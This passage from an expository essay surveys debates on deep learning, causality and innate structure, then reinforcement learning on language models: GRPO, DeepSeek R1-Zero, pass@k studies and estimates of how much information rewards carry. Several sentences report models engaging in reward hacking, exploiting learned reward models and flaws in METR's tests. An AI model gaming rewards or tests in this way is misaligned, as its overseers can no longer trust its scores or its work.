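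This calculation assumes that severity influenced who got the drug. If instead the drug had made the disease severe, with no other differences between the patients, the right comparison would be 58% with 72%, and the drug would be harmful. The hospital's figures are the same in both cases, so no amount of such data can show which is true. Pearl concluded that a system that only learns statistical patterns "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI".

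Pearl's argument applies less directly to RL, because an RL agent acts. An agent that gave a drug to patients at random would discover its effect without any theory of the disease. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, a 2023 interview with his co-author Mackenzie, Pearl placed RL at "level one and three-fourths". He said an agent can learn that one chess move leads to checkmate more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried. This is too strict for deep RL, since a network does estimate values for untried moves, though often badly.

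Pearl had changed his mind about language models by then. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he had expected people to program models of reality into machines in perhaps ten years, after which machines would begin to form their own. ChatGPT made him reconsider, because he had overlooked that text can contain causal information. He asked it about a prisoner facing two riflemen who both fire on a signal. After some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would have died even if one rifleman had held fire.

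The mathematics still holds for records of what happened, such as the hospital's figures, but a medical textbook also reports experiments and explains mechanisms, so a model that learns to predict its text can learn answers at all three levels. Pearl still believed that ChatGPT had no causal model and would not apply the lesson of the firing squad to a problem with the same structure. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues found in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that language models produced correct causal arguments with high probability across a wide range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against Pearl's doubt, because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and checking its predictions, and could not have looked them up in a text.

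### How much should people build in?

Marcus debated Yann LeCun at NYU in October 2017. According to the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, LeCun thought general learning mechanisms would matter most, while Marcus thought AI would remain limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains. Marcus presented his ten candidates for innate machinery. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that none of them needed to be innate.

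LeCun explained his reasons more fully at Stanford in February 2018, in a discussion with the language researcher Christopher Manning. The moderator, See (2018), reports in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* that LeCun called built-in structure a "necessary evil" because any assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He claimed that a network without convolution or similar constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He said the brain learns to detect edges without innate convolution. Manning considered structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data.

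Convolution is an awkward case for LeCun, who became famous for building it into neural networks. As Marcus pointed out, LeCun wrote in 1989 that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge. The two men also agreed more than their arguments suggest. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, and LeCun wrote in a November 2018 tweet, quoted in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, that something was obviously missing from AI but that deep learning would be part of the solution.

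The strongest argument against building in knowledge came from Richard Sutton, the RL researcher behind Dyna, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so an advantage from expert knowledge tends to be temporary. In chess, for example, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed when a program using massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. Sutton recommended relying on search and learning, and building in only methods for discovering structure, not the structure people have already discovered.

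Sutton would call AlphaZero's tree search a general method, while Marcus would call it innate structure. Their main disagreement is about what to add next. Marcus would build in concepts such as objects and causality, which Sutton would leave for the system to learn.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) objected in *A Better Lesson* that for most machine learning problems, a person still had to design a specific network before learning would go well. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarised his point as the claim that search and learning had succeeded only because of human ingenuity. People designed the transformer, which supports Brooks. But the same basic design now works for text, program code and images, and nobody built into it a concept of an object, a noun or a cause. The structure people supplied was much more general than the items on Marcus's list.

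### Scoring Marcus's predictions

Language models learned to use language flexibly and do a great deal of reasoning without built-in symbolic rules. This contradicts several of Marcus's claims from 2018. Today's models easily answer the kind of common-sense questions on which he thought deep learning had "little to offer", such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin.

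Marcus was also wrong about how progress would come. LeCun complained that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), but Marcus had discussed learning by predicting unlabelled data. He saw no advance there towards open-ended inference, yet predicting text then brought the largest advance of all. He was right that such systems would still need enormous amounts of data.

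Marcus's central claim, that networks fail far from their training examples, is harder to test. Models are pretrained on so much text that most everyday questions are close to something in it, so a correct answer to one, such as a question about a carrot, does not show that a model can extrapolate. Marcus had mentioned widening the training data as a partial remedy, but expected it to help more with images than with language. The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test, and the leading models' success on them is evidence against his claim.

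Other statements were too vague to score. "Deep learning may well be approaching a wall" has no date or measure of progress. Marcus also proposed challenges for future systems, including a school science test and using what was learned in one game to help with another, but he did not predict that deep learning would fail them.

He kept to his main conclusion in a later essay for Noema magazine, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. A language model that writes a program and runs it is using variables and explicit rules, even though it learned to write programs by training. His conclusion is compatible with most of the strongest systems of 2026 if this counts as a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic AI, but those systems are evidence against it if a hybrid needs symbolic machinery inside the model.

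### Proof checkers

The same ambiguity arises in mathematics, where many of the best results come from combining a language model with a proof checker. A proof checker such as Lean is a purely symbolic program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A checked proof about all whole numbers covers numbers that no training example contained, which is the kind of generalisation that Marcus's networks failed to achieve with odd numbers.

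DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early example, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method of search and reinforcement learning. The model proposed proof steps in Lean's formal language, and training rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and DeepMind's geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, the level of a silver medal.

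The people who set Olympiad problems already know solutions to them, but AlphaProof had to find its own proofs. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Supporters of symbolic AI can argue that the proof checker, Lean, makes these results trustworthy, and that long proofs by a network alone would be much harder to rely on. Supporters of deep learning can reply that a trained network came up with the ideas, because Lean can reject a faulty step but does not propose a better one. The network also wrote the proofs in formal language, which users of proof checkers had largely done themselves.

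The two parts contribute different things, so these results support a hybrid in which the symbolic part is a separate tool, but give little support to Marcus's proposal to build concepts such as objects and causality into the learner. The combination is also easiest to use in mathematics and programming, where exact rules determine whether an answer is correct. It is harder to use for tasks such as cleaning a kitchen with a robot, where no formal proof can establish success.

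## Reinforcement learning on top of language models

AlphaProof used RL to improve a language model that had already learned a great deal from pretraining. Irpan's 2018 post explaining why deep RL didn't work ended with nine ways it might come to work, including a similar approach. In 2022, OpenAI used this approach to make a language model follow instructions. Researchers now disagree about whether RL gives such a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

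### Irpan's list

Three of Irpan's ideas later came about in language models. The closest match was to use RL "just as the fine-tuning step", as AlphaGo had after imitating human games. Irpan also thought that agents might train on rewards learned from human ratings, and that good priors, meaning useful knowledge an agent has before it starts a task, could greatly shorten training.

The prior came from predicting text, which could prepare one system for mathematics, programming and conversation. Irpan had not suggested this. He thought a prior for real-world tasks would be very hard to design, and he was most excited about meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. A warehouse robot, for example, might start with a general ability to navigate and then learn the layout of one building. His list includes self-supervised learning, but as a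 way to give an agent a model of its world.

Other entries on Irpan's list have a mixed record. Learned models of the environment let agents learn Atari games much faster, but the usual RL methods for language models don't use such models. Irpan called transfer between tasks "absolutely the future", and RL on mathematics improved programming, though agents trained in one text environment gained little in others. He gave no dates or probabilities, and with nine entries some were likely to come true. Still, a prominent critic of deep RL already took the last-stage claim seriously in 2018.

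### From human ratings to checkable answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions. The model first learned from example responses. People then compared different outputs, and their preferences supplied the reward for RL, much as in the 2017 work by Christiano's group on simulated robots. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 only in its training on human data, not in its architecture. Raters found its answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably.

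A researcher in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that human preferences are an imperfect reward because they are subjective. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces them with a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, made this kind of training famous. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call large-scale RLVR the key driver behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek published its method in detail.

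### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A training step begins with a batch of questions, 32 in DeepSeek's case. The model writes 16 answers to each, and a program gives every answer a reward. GRPO then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

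The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For a group of *G* answers, it maximises

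$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing this ratio past a limit set by $\varepsilon$. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

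GRPO assigns the same advantage to every part of an answer. If the model makes a mistake but still reaches the right result, GRPO reinforces the mistake too, just as a policy gradient method gives credit to a poor move in a winning game.

PPO, the older method, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the language model, and predicting the reward is difficult when it comes only at the end. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, but it often needs far more answers per question, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In its first test, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on four mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 6 points.

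### R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base. They showed it no worked solutions first, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short prompt to instruct the model, which they called R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and they rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit such reward models during long training.

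R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Combining several attempts by majority vote raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score. Training took 10,400 steps, during which the model produced about 5.3 million answers. The answers grew longer as training went on, and the model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although nobody had given it examples of this behaviour during RL. In one algebra problem, it wrote "Wait, wait", mentioned an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

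But R1-Zero's ability to reason came from pretraining as well as reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, says the base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to the report, this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions from which RL could select the good ones. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer for RL to reinforce. The base model may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in its training data contained answers they had written.

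R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model by alternating supervised training with RL:

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
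| R1 Dev1 | A few thousand example solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Supervised training on a broader set | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and human preferences | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the broader set contained about 800,000 examples, including the best answers from the previous stage. Supervised training therefore used answers the model had found through RL.

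Together, the extra stages raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's. They helped far more with chat, where the last RL stage alone added 25 points. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. Checkable rewards and preference rewards therefore both worked well late in training, but DeepSeek could train on checkable rewards for much longer.

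### What pass@k measures

An average score cannot show whether RL taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more consistent on problems it could sometimes solve before. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical two-problem test, a base model solves each problem 2% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

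| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model is far better. With 35 or more attempts, the base model is ahead because it can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version after 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

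The base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had not created new reasoning abilities. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts the models were given, so training after pretraining can add abilities when a stronger model supplies the solutions.

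They also found that the base model would be likely to write the same solutions as the trained model. This evidence is thinner, since it comes from 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. They limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training or practice with many rounds of interaction might give a different result.

### Lucky answers

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and language models can guess much better than random.

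Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in June 2025 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. When only the answer counted, their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL-trained version, as Yue's group had found. When the reasoning also counted, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

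The trained model showed no such advantage on Minerva, and little on two easier sets of mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues thought this might be because RL training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics and answers in other forms.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used a small language model to judge them. The model checked each solution several times, and the researchers confirmed some of the hardest judgments themselves. However, the model had learned from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, so it may have favoured reasoning in the style that RL produces.

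Yue and colleagues had anticipated that some correct answers might be lucky. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, where guessing is a bigger concern, they found one for five of six problems, but six is too small a sample to be conclusive. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

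Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. If 20% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer compared with 10% of the faulty ones, the sound solutions have an average advantage of about 1.5 and the faulty ones about −0.4. This explains how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning, but not how a model could learn a kind of reasoning it never samples, since GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

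### Counting gains and losses

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded which problems a model could solve only before RLVR and which only after it, usually with thousands of attempts at each problem. One model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 48 problems and lost 175, and it could solve 2,388 both before and after. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

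Every model tested lost more problems than it gained, though often only slightly more. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 problems and lost 23 out of almost 3,000.

The individual tasks differ a great deal:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved everything.
- On a task about counting legs, RL raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.
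- On three other puzzles, including another graph-colouring task, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

These counts depend on what the researchers treat as the starting point. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before this round of RL, so abilities that R1 had developed through its own RL could count as ones the smaller model had before RL.

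Wu and colleagues also pointed out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so no solution is strictly absent from a base model. Whether the model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If a solution turns up once in a billion attempts and RL makes it common, it is new for any practical purpose.

### Help with problems the model always fails

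Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. For 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, they trained it on solutions written with help from a stronger model. Then they applied ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

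The new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the new method made 226 of these solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 cases they could solve before.

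The result shows that RL can be part of a process that extends what a model can solve, but the teacher's solutions also helped, so the gain can't be attributed to reward alone. In the same experiments, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 20% to 10% for a Llama model of similar size. Scores on such a small test are noisy, but the Qwen3-8B gain is too large to dismiss easily, and it is a counterexample to the view that ordinary RLVR can never extend what a model can solve.

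Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although Wen's group had trusted the same model to judge AIME solutions. A setting such as the maximum answer length may have lowered its score, in which case part of the improvement could come from learning to work within that setting.

### When reliability becomes ability

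For someone who needs one answer and can't check it, a rise in the success rate on a problem from 2% to 90% is a large gain in ability, regardless of how the models compare at 256 attempts. The base model's rare correct answers are useful mainly when a program can identify them, as Lean can by checking proofs, and even then the failed attempts use computing time.

The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and RL raises the success rate for each step from 60% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from

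$$0.6^{30}\approx0.0000002\qquad\text{to}\qquad0.95^{30}\approx0.21$$

The base model could do every step, but it would need millions of attempts to complete the task once, while the trained model would need about five. These invented numbers exaggerate the difference, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they show how more reliable steps can make a previously infeasible task practical. Most of the evidence against RLVR comes from problems that a model answers in a single reply, where this effect is harder to see.

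The pass@k experiments are therefore consistent with the last-stage claim. But they weaken the hope that, at least with the methods tested so far, a language model could keep gaining new abilities through RLVR alone, the way AlphaZero kept improving at chess.

### Was the Atari period a misstep?

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thinks the field tried to build agents too soon. In October 2025, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the years of RL on games had been "a misstep", and that OpenAI had made it too. At the time, he doubted that games would lead to general AI, and wanted an agent that could do something like an accountant's work.

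Karpathy's own project at OpenAI failed for a related reason. It was part of Universe, a collection of environments, and aimed to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The reward was too sparse for an agent that began by pressing keys at random. Irpan had heard in 2018 that Universe was too difficult and that little had come of it. Karpathy said that an agent first needs useful internal representations of text and the world, and that developers now succeed in training agents for the same kind of work because they start from a language model, which already has them.

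This is a strong argument against the from-scratch claim, because the goal stayed the same and the starting point changed. Researchers were wrong to try RL before language models, but "misstep" is a little harsh for the whole period, because some of their tools were ready when language models arrived. PPO came out of that work and became a standard way to train language models with RL, and Christiano's group developed its method of learning from human preferences on games and simulated robots.

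Richard Sutton disagrees. As Patel summarised his view, a general AI should work out what is going on from raw experience, as animals do, without first going through "millions of years of training". Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, he said, and it got that ability from evolution, not RL. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which RL can work.

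Patel objected that evolution can't hand down knowledge the way pretraining does, because three gigabytes of DNA is far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution seems instead to supply a method of learning. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general ways of solving problems, and that the knowledge may hold models back because they rely on it too much. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving, which would bring a language model somewhat closer to the kind of learner Sutton wants.

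## What a reward costs in computation

In 2016, LeCun used bit counts to compare RL with prediction in general. Developers now train the same language model with both, so the two can be compared token by token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, did this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website. He concluded that RL offers a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

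### One bit after 10,000 tokens

In pretraining, the model learns from every token, which carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Ord estimated about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because context makes the next token fairly predictable. As a rough check, he assumed that GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ weights, which can store about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That is enough storage for 3 bits per token, though it doesn't show that the network learned that much.

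A reasoning model in RL writes a whole solution before it gets a reward. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. If the reward is only pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from more than 10,000 tokens, or about 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 used about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would make the ratio about three million.

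Ord acknowledged that these figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less than the available information, and some of that information is of little use. The pretraining total includes the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, for example, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

Ord suggested that RL had worked so well on reasoning models because it teaches a narrow set of skills in depth. He thought the shortage of information would appear as a lack of breadth, so new models would surprise people less often with abilities that nobody had trained. The transfer experiments described earlier give this explanation only mixed support.

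### Rarely solved tasks

One bit per attempt is itself the best case. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, the average is only the 0.011 bits given earlier, made up as follows:

$$0.001\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.001}+0.999\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.999}\approx0.0100+0.0014=0.0114\text{ bits}$$

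Most of this information comes from the one success, which provides 10 bits. Each failure is so predictable that it provides only about a thousandth of a bit. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have to write almost 900,000 tokens, on average, for each bit.

Patel compared this with showing the model the right answer. In his simplest case, the answer is a single token, so an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets it right on average once in 100,000 attempts.

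| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

Patel inferred from the scaling of language models that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that began at the bottom of the table would therefore spend most of its training at success rates where rewards give it almost no information. This also helps explain why self-play was so productive in Go and Dota 2, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where each result carries the most information.

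The Countdown experiments only partly fit this account. Evolution strategies improved a small model that almost never succeeded at first, so the rewards evidently contained enough information for training with a method other than GRPO.

### 10,000 times the computation

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a second essay from 2025, estimated what RL costs in practice. He compared it with inference, the computation a model uses while answering, which grows when it writes longer chains of reasoning. His main evidence came from OpenAI's own charts of scores on AIME problems:

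| What OpenAI increased | Increase in computation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% |
| RL training, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% |
| RL training, o1 and then o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% |

A hundredfold increase in RL training raised scores about half as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. Because scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference took about 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord also compared models at equal scores. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's score with about a third as many tokens, which fits the same pattern.

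RL had nevertheless improved models with little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, ten times as much RL might raise the total compute for training from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more improvements from RL that would need little extra compute. After that, progress would depend mostly on letting models think for longer, which requires more compute each time someone uses them.

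Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI progress, agreed that extra inference often improves performance more than extra RL does. But it called the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin, because the slopes come from a few data points on charts with no numbers on the computation axis. Ord had found a later version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range, so the shortage of data points is the more serious problem.

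A small error in the slope changes Ord's estimate considerably. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in computation, a 60-point gain requires about 4,300 times the computation, less than half of Ord's round figure of 10,000. Better algorithms could change the result much more. Epoch AI cited a study in which an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at far smaller scales than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100.

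Inference also gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. Ord's estimate fairly describes how OpenAI's early reasoning models improved on one mathematics contest, but it is weak evidence about the limits of RL in general.

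### Large gains from few rewards

In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, wrote that RL usually improves a language model very quickly, even though rewards carry so little information that it should be very slow. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand steps. Sometimes ten steps are enough for a strong gain, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

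*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, counted one bit of reward information for each of the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote during RL. The rewards total less than a megabyte, yet they raised the model's score on AIME 2024 about fivefold. At 3 bits per token, the model's pretraining text held about eight million times as much information.

Counting training steps makes RL look more efficient than it is, since each step may require the model to generate hundreds of long answers. R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps, so the biggest gains don't come in ten steps. The puzzle remains, however, because there were few rewards by any count.

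Millidge offered an explanation that he labelled speculative. Most of the information in pretraining is about predicting text, so the little that would help with a particular task gets lost among the rest. A reward carries little information, but all of it is about success. A pretrained model also needs only a slight change to succeed, and a few relevant bits can specify that change. An Atari agent needed far more bits because it had to learn to see, move and plan from reward alone. On this account, Ord and Patel counted correctly, and their count explains why RL from scratch was so slow.

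### Are the bits well aimed?

Millidge's first premise overstates how useful rewards are, because GRPO also reinforces any mistakes in an answer that turns out right. Millidge acknowledged that the signal can be very noisy, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the reward measures what people want. When it doesn't, as with the models that exploited flaws in METR's tests, the bits train the model toward something other than what people want.

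An experiment published five months before his essay supports the comparison with imitation. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, which adjusted the existing weights in fixed directions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RL raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

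Morris and colleagues gave nearly the same reason as Millidge. Supervised training has to reproduce every token of a solution, including accidents of wording, and a tiny update can't store all of it. In RL, features of an answer unrelated to the reward average out over many attempts. But their supervised examples came from outside the model, so the model also had to learn an unfamiliar style, which may account for part of the gap.

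Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows that a signal on every token is not harmful in itself. In its method, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher was to write it. The researchers first trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in under ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation.

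Dense feedback therefore works very well when it comes from something that can already do the task. This fits Millidge's emphasis on aim, but it also supports Ord, since supplying more information per attempt saved most of the computation. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines proposed that most of the computation in RL goes into searching for a good strategy, which a student can then copy with little computation.

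### A short distance from success

The experiment with 13 numbers is even better evidence for Millidge's second premise. Stored at 16 bits each, the numbers take up 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The finished update could hold less than a four-hundredth of that.

The gain on GSM8K may exaggerate how much the model learned from the 26-byte update. With a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% before the update, so some of the improvement probably came from presenting answers properly. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of mathematics problems, updating 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

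Morris and colleagues thought the model might already have the necessary knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Their best results came from Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the result beyond mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL, then used it as the teacher for a copy that could change only through a tiny update. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the copies kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, although their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Training the tiny updates directly with RL worked less well, which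 again suggests that dense feedback is more effective.

Such a small update cannot hold the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems. Zhu and colleagues used this to prove lower bounds on the copies' accuracy on new problems of the same kind. In all four areas the bounds were above the original model's accuracy, so the update had taught the copies something that generalized, at least within each area.

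Pretraining makes such small changes sufficient. Gan and Isola's random search, for example, hardly ever improved a model that hadn't been pretrained. But lack of knowledge explains only part of the Atari agents' slowness. EfficientZero also started each game from random weights, yet it learned in two hours because it predicted what would happen next as well as collecting rewards.

### More than one bit per attempt

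Grading an attempt only as right or wrong limits its reward to one bit of information. Rewarding progress along the way or giving partial credit at the end would raise that limit. In principle, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

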